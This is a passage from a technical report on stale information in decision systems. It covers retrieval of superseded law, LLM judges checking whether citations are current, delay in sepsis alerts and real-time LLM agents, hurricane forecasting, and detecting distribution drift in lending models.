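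Of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, 51% cited law that has since changed. For the Supreme Court, the share was 67%. A system that looks up old decisions will therefore often find reasoning based on a version of the law that is no longer in force, although this doesn't mean that half of new cases need the old law.

### Current and outdated text together

Keeping both versions in the store creates another problem, because the model may receive both. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HoH*, using changes to Wikipedia in 2024. They built 96,124 questions about facts that had changed, of the kind "Who is the president of the United States?", where the newest answer is the right one. Their search engine held both old and current versions of the articles.

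When the search engine ignored dates, its first five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving older documents less weight cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70%. Penalising age removes some good information because an old document can still be correct.

Ouyang and colleagues then gave three models a current passage and two irrelevant ones, with or without an outdated passage. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. In the table, the remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

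| | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Llama 70B answered 88% correctly with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen did better with the oldest first (62%, compared with 41%). All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

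An outdated document can also mislead a model that already knows the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that each model had answered correctly without help and asked them again with one outdated document added. In one experiment, a Llama model then got 30% of the questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 74 of 83 medical questions that it had previously answered correctly.

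### Language models as checkers

A second language model could check whether the documents behind an answer are still current. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four such judges on internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document after its replacement, which the judge should reject. They also wrote three correct answers:

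- one citing the new document
- one citing the old document on a date before its replacement
- one citing a different document that a newer one had updated but not replaced

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and Gemma 4 26B 31. Each judge also wrongly rejected 6 to 9 of the 48 citations of updated documents. When the researchers added a line from the publisher's record, the judges caught 47 or 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in that record would have caught all 48.

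Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, which then listed the old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| | Texts only | With the record | With the record marked as unverified | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
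| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they usually approved the outdated citation without comment. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the record. Warnings helped three of the judges but also brought back most of the false alarms that the record had prevented.

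Each judge caught almost every replacement that the record contained. These figures suggest that, if gaps in the record are random, GPT-5.5 and Gemini would catch more replacements with the record than without it only if it held at least about nine in ten of all replacements. For Claude and Gemma, about two-thirds would be enough. This rough estimate ignores the false alarms that a record prevents, and it rests on only 48 replacements, in which the new document often repeated much of the old one's abstract.

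Checkers can also reject correct citations. In an earlier trial, an open Qwen model caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 that had been correct on their date, so it was rejecting almost any old document. A test with only outdated citations would have made it look nearly as good as GPT-5.5.

### Which remedies work

Labeling a document with its dates of validity helps models avoid outdated answers if the label includes an end date. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document with a question dated either while the document's advice still applied or after it had stopped applying. With dates alone, the models' answers changed little. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

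A document seldom includes the date it stops being valid, because nobody knows that date at publication. When a replacement appears, someone has to add the date to the old version and keep that version. *Bundesrecht* (2026), an open collection of German statutes, holds no earlier versions, so it links old citations to the current text even if the rule has changed.

Selecting text by date has the most support. The German and Thai systems first removed versions that were not in force and then ranked the rest, while the French system ranked the articles first and then picked the right version of each. Either way, the result depends on choosing the right date. In the auditor case, the date of the negligent audit counts, not the date of the later loss. Some of the Thai cases relied on statutes no longer in force when the court ruled, so a filter based on the decision date could remove the text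 the court applied. Re-ranking the results to favour newer documents is a weaker measure. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, it reduced the errors caused by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but it could favour outdated text when the dates were wrong.

Removing outdated text would suit a system that only applies current rules. *HoH* suggests that this could improve accuracy, since Llama 70B was right 93% of the time without an outdated passage and 81% with one. But the French and Thai results show the drawback when a case falls under an earlier rule, such as a refund request for something bought before the policy changed. Keeping the old text and filtering it by date avoids this problem.

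The least tested remedy is refusing to decide when nobody can establish which text is current. Prior and colleagues told their models to refuse a question if the models had too little information. Answering from memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 post-cutoff questions and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. ChatGPT-5.2 refused 3 of the 84 multi-provision questions when answering from memory and 20 when it received provisions found by similarity search. Its conclusions were nevertheless right more often with the provisions. These counts don't show whether the models refused the questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

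Shah and colleagues let their judges report that the record conflicted with the texts or that they could not confirm a document was current. In the 24 cases where the replacement had been deleted, Gemini gave one of these reports 14 times, Gemma three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. An ordinary program might be more dependable, because it could pass a case to a person whenever the store held no version valid on the relevant date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) similarly requires that a system be able to report that no version was in force, but none of these studies measured how well such a rule works.

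Facts about a person need a different check, because no new document appears when an applicant leaves her job. The lender could record when it last confirmed each fact and ask her again if too much time has passed. It would still miss any changes after her reply.

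## What delay does to a decision

Information can become outdated between the time a system receives it and the time anyone acts on the result. Decision latency, the time from an event to the action taken on it, has four parts: measuring the event, transferring the data, computing a recommendation and waiting for a person to respond. Label delay, the wait to learn how a decision turned out, is a separate problem that slows learning from past cases.

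### Where the time goes

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment matters. Suppose a hospital patient starts to deteriorate at 9:30. A nurse takes blood at 10:00, and the laboratory finishes its analysis at 10:45. The result stays in the patient's record until 11:00, when the hospital's sepsis model next runs. The model produces an alert within a few seconds, a nurse sees it at 11:10, and a doctor orders antibiotics at 11:30. Of these two hours, measurement took 75 minutes, the wait for the model's next run took 15 and the human response took 30, so a faster model would have saved at most a few seconds.

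In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a real system of this kind at four US health systems. The model, made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a new test result waits 7.5 minutes on average before it can affect a score. The blood test itself can take longer than that. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. Depending on the health system, 10–30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that first hour and before a blood count was available. Running the model faster would not have produced a usable score for these patients in time.

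With language models, computation can account for almost all the delay. In Aggarwal and Welleck's tests (*Gym-Anything-RT*, 2026), sending an action to a computer game and receiving the resulting screenshot took a median of under 50 milliseconds, while the models often took more than ten seconds to choose an action. Smaller models can be much faster. *System-One RSI* (2026) cites 50–200 milliseconds for compact models that answer in a single pass, without intermediate reasoning, though long prompts or several images can make them several times slower.

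### Speed against accuracy

A slower method is worth using only if its extra accuracy outweighs the value lost while waiting. If p is the chance that a method is right, and V(t) is the share of the decision's value that remains when the answer arrives at time t, the best method is the one with the highest

p × V(t)

Suppose one method is right 70% of the time after 1 minute, and another is right 85% of the time after 30 minutes. The table shows the expected value of each if a right decision loses a fixed percentage of its starting value every minute.

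| Loss per minute | 70% right after 1 minute | 85% right after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.6% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

If r is the loss per minute, the methods are equally good when 0.70(1 − r) = 0.85(1 − 30r). This gives 24.8r = 0.15, so they break even at a loss of about 0.6% a minute.

The calculation treats a wrong decision as worth nothing, but wrong decisions often do harm. Suppose a wrong decision does as much harm as an immediate right one does good. At a loss of 1% a minute, the slow method is then worth 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and the fast one 0.69 − 0.30 = 0.39, so the slow method becomes the better choice.

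A decision's value can also disappear at a deadline instead of falling steadily. If a decision keeps its full value for 40 minutes and is then worthless, the slow method is still the better choice as long as measurement, transfer and the human response take less than 10 minutes in total. If they take 15, its answer arrives too late.

Delay can also make a correct answer wrong. A method may be right 85% of the time about the situation it received as input, but less often about the situation half an hour later. In that case, both p and V fall with time.

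### Language models that have to act in time

Most tests of language models as agents pause the environment while the model decides, as *System1-Arena* (2026) points out. These tests measure how good the decisions are but not the effect of delay. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let the environment keep running while the model decided.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a simulated stock market built from one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon. When a trading opportunity appeared, every model received the same information, and those that answered sooner got better prices. They used Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and sped some up by storing numbers with fewer bits, which makes calculations faster but less exact.

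| Model size and average bits per number | Time per decision (milliseconds) | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, 7.2 bits | 713 | 26.5% |
| 14 billion, 6.4 bits | 623 | 12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 | −12.9% |

Compressing the larger model to speed it up helped until the compression made its decisions worse. The smaller model was faster but lost money because it made bad trades. The exact figures are not very reliable. Another version of the smaller model took 386 milliseconds, almost the same as the 394 in the table, and lost only 7.3%. Kang and colleagues also reported only the best compression setting for each model, and returns this high in a single day are unlikely in a real market.

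The best balance was different in *Street Fighter*, a fighting game. A model with 3 billion parameters did best, taking about 200 milliseconds per decision. One with 1.5 billion parameters took 142 milliseconds but did worse. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents in three simple games. One used DeepSeek V3, which answers quickly, and the other used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length. The games moved on after the model had produced a fixed amount of text, whether or not it had chosen an action. As the time allowed for each step fell to an eighth, the long-reasoning agent's score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. The quick agent's score held up under time pressure but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the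 games became harder.

One of the games was *Snake*, in which the player steers a growing snake towards food. The long-reasoning agent planned from the snake's position when it started thinking. By the time the agent finished, the snake had moved, and following the plan steered it into a wall. Simply cutting the reasoning short did not help, because the unfinished answers usually contained no action.

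A third agent ran both models in parallel. The slow one kept planning, while the quick one chose each action based on the latest position and whatever the slow one had written so far. This agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure and from 0.88 to 0.50 as difficulty increased. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) similarly uses a slow model's reasoning to improve a fast model's decisions without pausing the game.

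These models were from 2024 and early 2025, but more capable ones still have trouble acting in time. Aggarwal and Welleck tested several on 100 small computer games that require quick reactions. In one, the player has to enter a code by clicking keys that keep moving. They could run each game at normal speed, slow it down or pause it while the model was thinking. The table shows how many of the 100 games OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved at two settings for how much it reasons.

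| | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 8 | 9 |
| Slowed down 64 times | 42 | 57 |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58 | 75 |

With extra reasoning, the model solved 17 more games when the games paused for it, but only one more at normal speed. One author, seeing the games for the first time, solved 9 out of 20 at normal speed and took 2.2 minutes on average, while Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt at very high effort.

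Astra solved 31 games at normal speed when it could write and run programs, compared with 9 when it couldn't. In the game with the moving keys, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra did its slow reasoning while writing the script, which could then react quickly. A fitted loan model gains speed in a similar way, because the slow work of learning from past cases is done before the applicant arrives. However, a script can only handle situations its author prepared for.

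*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports a similar result from a shooting game. An agent using GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, took more than five seconds per decision and hit only 0.43 enemies per game. In another set-up, a much smaller language model picked a target about once a second, and fixed rules aimed and fired. Every shot hit, but this accuracy came from the rules rather than the model.

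These games exaggerate how much delay matters for most decisions about risk. Aggarwal and Welleck designed theirs so that delay would hurt, but a ten-second delay makes almost no difference to a loan decision. The results are more relevant to tasks such as controlling a machine, where the situation changes while the model is still reasoning.

### Hurricane forecasts with a fixed deadline

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. Each forecast has a nominal starting time, such as 12:00 UTC, and comes out three hours later. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the center deals with models that take longer than three hours.

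The Global Forecast System (GFS) is a physics-based model of the world's weather. Its 12:00 run is ready at about 16:00, an hour after the center issues its 15:00 forecast. The center calls the GFS a late model because its run isn't ready in time for forecasters to use. An early model is ready before the deadline.

Forecasters therefore use the previous GFS run, which started at 06:00, and adjust it to the storm's present position. Suppose the 06:00 run predicted the storm would be at 20.0° north and 60.0° west at 12:00, but it is actually at 20.3° north and 60.5° west. In simplified form, the adjustment moves every later position in the forecast 0.3° north and 0.5° west. A program also smooths the forecast and adjusts the predicted intensity to match the latest observation. The result counts as an early model.

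The adjustment corrects the storm's starting point but doesn't add new information about the surrounding winds. If the storm is off its predicted track because those winds have changed, the rest of the forecast may still be wrong. The forecast is also older than its 12:00 start time suggests, since its 72-hour prediction comes from hour 78 of the 06:00 run. The center limits this problem by using runs at most 12 hours old.

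The center accepts a slightly lower p in the earlier formula to avoid missing its deadline. It can correct some errors six hours later, or sooner with a special advisory if the storm changes unexpectedly. But people find it harder to plan when forecasts change.

The center first used AI models in real-time forecasting in 2025. Some were not reliably available in time for forecasters to use, although one from Google DeepMind was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead.

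### The first Epic Sepsis Model

A warning can also arrive before its official deadline but too late to help. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100, and its inputs included antibiotics.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. About 6,900 hospitalisations therefore had an alert, and only 843 of them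 (12%) involved sepsis.

Epic had reported much better results, but it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later examined timing more closely at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and repeated the test with progressively earlier cut-off times. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis, as signs of treatment.

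| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

For only the scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Before any sign of treatment, precision was about the same as the overall sepsis rate, so an alert gave doctors almost no new information.

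### Why a late alert can score well

In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria. A model could therefore produce an alert after the doctor already suspected sepsis and still be counted as having predicted it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,100 patients, 100 develop sepsis and 1,000 do not. Doctors order blood cultures for 80 of the first group and 100 of the second. A model gives a high score to every patient with an order and a low score to everyone else. Its AUC is 0.85, its recall is 80% and its precision is 44%. If the orders came an hour before the patients met the sepsis criteria, the model would also appear to give an hour's warning. But every alert concerns a patient whose doctor already suspects an infection, and the model misses the same 20 patients as the doctors. Before the orders, all patients have the same score, so the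 AUC is 0.5.

This is a form of shortcut learning in which the shortcut is the doctor's judgement. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said the team suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' suspicions.

The doctors' orders probably do not explain the whole drop in the AUC. Predictions made before treatment are also based on less information, since patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at that point, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop could come from having to predict earlier.

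An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis. A lactate test was the first sign in 47% of the cases, and a doctor might order one as a precaution without planning to treat the patient. An alert at that point could still speed up treatment. But Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work by Burgin and colleagues that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the Epic model.

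### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a long series of decision trees, like the loan model described earlier, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past cases. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. They also measured its AUC using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. To measure precision, they set a separate threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test data.

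| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before the first order, for correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out because there was no blood count in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

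The new version's AUC barely falls when the doctors' orders are excluded, which is a clear improvement on the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and it did worse at every site. This comparison is more useful than comparing the new figures with Kamran's 0.47, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The recall of 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Counting them as missed would lower recall to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. A faster blood test might therefore help more in Michigan than a better model.

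False alarms are still common. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the rest more accurate.

The result also depends on what counts as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies of such models count each patient once. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. The AUC then ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 across the four health systems, and precision was only 2–4%. These per-score figures are a better guide for a nurse deciding what to do about an alert now than the per-patient figures, which show whether the model can pick out people who need watching during their stay.

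The second version could still learn from doctors' actions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the model's inputs. The definition of sepsis used by Wong, Currey and colleagues also required a culture and antibiotics, so they left out anyone whose sepsis was never treated. The alerts may have created some of the cases they appeared to predict, by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect less likely.

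### Whether alerts help patients

An AUC does not measure whether patients received treatment sooner or were more likely to survive. Two 2022 papers in *Nature Medicine* examined these questions for another model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In one, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose clinician did not.

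This is more direct evidence of a benefit than the Epic studies provide, and it suggests the human response can matter as much as the model. But the researchers did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Although they adjusted for how ill patients were, clinicians who responded quickly may also have provided better care in other ways.

Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure how the revised Epic model affected deaths. They would have preferred to compare the two versions silently, without influencing doctors, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

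## Detecting change and updating the system

The obvious response to changing conditions is to refit the model on recent cases, which requires deciding how many older ones to keep. Older cases may reflect risks that no longer apply, but a model fitted only to the newest cases has fewer to learn from, so chance variation affects it more.

### How much history to keep

Suppose a lender predicts next month's default rate by averaging the rates of the last w months. The true rate rises by d each month, the lender makes m loans a month, and v is the variance of a single loan's outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a default rate of p.

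Drift makes the average too low. The newest month in the window is one month older than the month the lender wants to predict, and the oldest is w months older. Their average age is (w + 1)/2 months, so the average falls short by d(w + 1)/2. Chance adds a variance of v/(mw), because the average covers mw loans. The expected squared error is therefore about

d²(w + 1)²/4 + v/(mw)

The table uses a default rate of about 5%, 1,000 loans a month and a drift of 0.1 percentage points a month. The total is the square root of the expected squared error.

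| Months of history | Error from drift (points) | Error from chance (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 24 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.26 |

Keeping four months of loans is the best choice. Keeping two years gives the lender six times as many cases but almost triples the error.

Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero shows what the best window depends on:

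w²(w + 1) = 2v/(md²)

A lender should keep fewer months of past loans when drift is faster or when it makes more loans a month. A lender with only 100 loans a month should keep about ten months and would still have a typical error of 0.88 points. A model with many features has a similar shortage of data even at a large lender, because it estimates risks for many kinds of applicant and only a fraction of the loans apply to each.

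The formula assumes that the rate moves in the same direction every month and that the lender doesn't correct for the trend. If each monthly move were equally likely to be up or down, the moves would partly cancel out, and the best window in this example would be about 12 months.

In practice, nobody knows d. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses the same split between statistical error and drift error for more general problems. Its method starts with a very small window and enlarges it as long as a test on the data supports this, without estimating the drift directly. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that a method of this kind can come within a constant factor of the error limit for the best window, even without advance information about whether there is any drift. That factor could still be large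 enough to matter to a lender, so the result is more useful as a guarantee than as a forecast of performance.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

A four-month window gives full weight to a loan from four months ago and none to a loan from five months ago. RIDER, a method from Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, replaces the cut-off with weights. The model is fitted to minimise

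β₁E₁ + β₂E₂ + … + β_K E_K

where E₁ is its average error on cases from the latest period, E₂ its average error on cases from the period before, and so on. The weights β add up to 1.

RIDER is meant for the changes that remain after the developer accounts for trends, seasons and other predictable changes. Jeong and colleagues assume these remaining changes are random and affect all kinds of case in the same irregular way. They also assume that the similarity between two periods depends only on how far apart they are. The developer would have to account for a steady rise in defaults, like the one in the window example, before using RIDER.

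The weighted mix of past periods should resemble the coming period, which favours recent cases, but concentrating the weight on a few periods increases the error from chance. Under a standard time-series model, Jeong and colleagues derive weights that combine an equal share for every period, an extra share for the latest one, and a share that shrinks by a constant factor with each period further back.

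For example, a lender with four past periods could spread 40% of the weight equally, give another 20% to the latest period, and divide the remaining 40% so that each period gets half as much as the one after it. The weights would then be 51%, 21%, 15% and 13%, from newest to oldest. The lender can choose the proportions by testing different ones on past data.

Jeong and colleagues tested RIDER on the yearbook portraits described earlier, with training data from before 1970 and test data from after. They took networks that other researchers had trained with 11 different methods and fitted a new final step to each, using RIDER's weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points for 10 of the 11 methods. Each average comes from only three networks. The main comparison also doesn't include a final step refitted with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the refitting itself.

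A test on 15 stock indices is more informative about the weights. Models predicted how much prices would fluctuate the next day, with a new model fitted each week from 2006 to 2012. RIDER had lower errors than equal weights or a model fitted only to the last ten weeks. It did about as well as exponential weighting, a common method in finance in which a case's weight halves every fixed period. Exponential weights are simpler, so a developer could reasonably start with them. RIDER's theory also helps explain why they work.

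### Outcomes that arrive late

Windows and weights can only use cases whose outcomes are known. If outcomes arrive L months late, the newest usable month is L months older than before, and the expected squared error becomes

d²(L + (w + 1)/2)² + v/(mw)

With a 12-month delay, the best window in the lender's example shrinks to two months, and the typical error rises from 0.43 to 1.44 points. Even an unlimited number of loans would only reduce the error to 1.3 points, because the newest known outcomes are 13 months older than the month the lender is predicting.

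Lenders face delays this long or longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. A weather service, by contrast, finds out the next day whether a one-day forecast was right. Even a three-day delay would leave the error in the example at 0.43 points.

Whether a delay matters also depends on how fast conditions change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the time the change takes. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, 1 as a boundary case and 2 as unsafe, because the old pattern has disappeared before its labels arrive. If the risk of self-employed applicants changed over four years, a lender with a one-year delay would have a ratio of 0.25. If layoffs changed the risk of salaried applicants in a month, the same lender's ratio would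 be 12.

Using an early outcome that helps predict the final one can shorten the delay. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, tested this on asylum seekers in the Netherlands. They wanted to predict what share of their first two years people would spend in work, so that officials could place them in a suitable region. For people arriving in June 2018, the latest two-year results came from arrivals before June 2016, but one-year results were available for arrivals up to June 2017.

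Their method first uses data on earlier arrivals to estimate how two-year employment depends on a person's features and first-year employment. It then applies this relation to more recent arrivals to predict their two-year results. Finally, it fits a model to these predictions using the features alone, since a new arrival has no employment record yet. The squared error was 20–25% lower than when using only old two-year results or only recent one-year results.

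A lender could use missed payments in the same way. Suppose 40% of borrowers on older loans who missed a payment in the first three months later defaulted, compared with 3% of the others. If the share who miss an early payment rises from 5% to 10%, the expected default rate rises from about 4.9% to 6.7%. The lender can see this long before the loans mature.

The method Bansak and colleagues propose depends on the link between early and final outcomes staying the same. When they weakened that link artificially, the method lost some of its advantage but still did better than old two-year results alone. The payment holidays of 2020 would have weakened the link for lenders. Bansak and colleagues also note that their method can do worse when the most recent period is unusual, such as a pandemic year, and conditions then return to normal.

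### Comparing inputs and outcomes

A lender who can't yet see outcomes can at least check whether its applicants have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides applicants into groups, calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

for each group, and adds up the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the usual level for a significant shift.

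The table shows the results of this check, and of two checks that need outcomes, for the lender with 800 salaried and 200 self-employed applicants. The average squared error was 0.034 before any change.

| Change | PSI | Average squared error | Defaults per 1,000, forecast | Defaults per 1,000, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix moves to 500 and 500, risks stay the same | 0.42 | 0.055 | 60 | 60 |
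| Self-employed risk doubles, mix stays the same | 0 | 0.050 | 36 | 56 |
| Recession raises the odds of default equally for everyone | 0.0005 | 0.055 | 37 | 60 |

The PSI exceeds 0.2 only when the mix of applicants changes, which is the one case where the model's risk estimates are still right. The average error rises in all three cases. It rises even when the mix changes because outcomes are harder to predict for self-employed applicants. Comparing forecast with actual defaults correctly shows in each case whether the risk estimates are still right. In practice, a lender should also make this comparison for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

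*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes the same problem in standard detection programs. Programs that monitor a model's errors classify every alarm as concept shift, even when only the mix of cases has changed, while programs that monitor the inputs can only report a change in the mix. Mistaking a change in the mix for concept shift can lead to retraining a model whose risk estimates still hold, which uses labels unnecessarily and can make the model's calibration worse. Oda built a monitor to tell the two kinds of change apart. It made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial data, but with so few runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

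Input checks miss concept shift because they only measure P(X). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged cannot be detected without labels. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and defaults in a test on 1.37 million Lending Club loans, none of his four monitors registered any change. They could not have, because they use only the features and the model's scores, and he had changed neither.

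Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show how far a model can decline in this way. They studied a model that uses survey data on technology workers' mental health to predict whether a person has sought treatment. The model relied heavily on whether people said their mental health interfered with their work. The researchers simulated the survey and gradually weakened the link between that answer and treatment, as might happen if more people turned to self-help. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

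Two of the three kinds of input monitor that Lafrance and colleagues used raised no alarm. The third raised an alarm at 9 of the 15 settings between no change and a 35% weakening of the link. The researchers treat these alarms as noise because they began while precision was still 0.78 and did not become more frequent as the change grew.

Some programs estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities, which works only while the model is calibrated. If the risk of self-employed applicants doubled, the estimate would still put the lender's average squared error at 0.034, but the true error would be 0.050. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that these estimates usually overstate performance under concept shift.

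### False alarms

Outcome checks also raise false alarms, because the number of defaults varies by chance. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and forecasts 36 defaults, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is about 5.8. An alarm set at two standard deviations from the forecast would go off by mistake in about one check in 20. Over 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. If the default risk of self-employed applicants doubled, this alarm would detect the change from one month's loans about 89% of the time.

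Setting the alarm at three standard deviations cuts the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting the change from one month's loans to about 64%. A lender with long label delays has good reason to accept more false alarms, because if it waits another month for confirmation, it will approve another month of loans using the wrong risk estimates.

Input checks have the opposite problem when there are many cases, because statistical tests then detect changes too small to matter. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants a month, and the share who are self-employed rises from 20% to 20.5%. This change would be significant in a standard test, but it raises the expected default rate only from 3.60% to 3.64%. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in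 practice. When he compared later loans in his own data with those from a fixed early period, ordinary drift eventually pushed the combined warning score to its maximum, so the score was no longer useful as a warning.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes watching only the cases near a model's decision threshold, where a change is more likely to affect decisions. In its tests, this produced far fewer false alarms than watching all the features. The method can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

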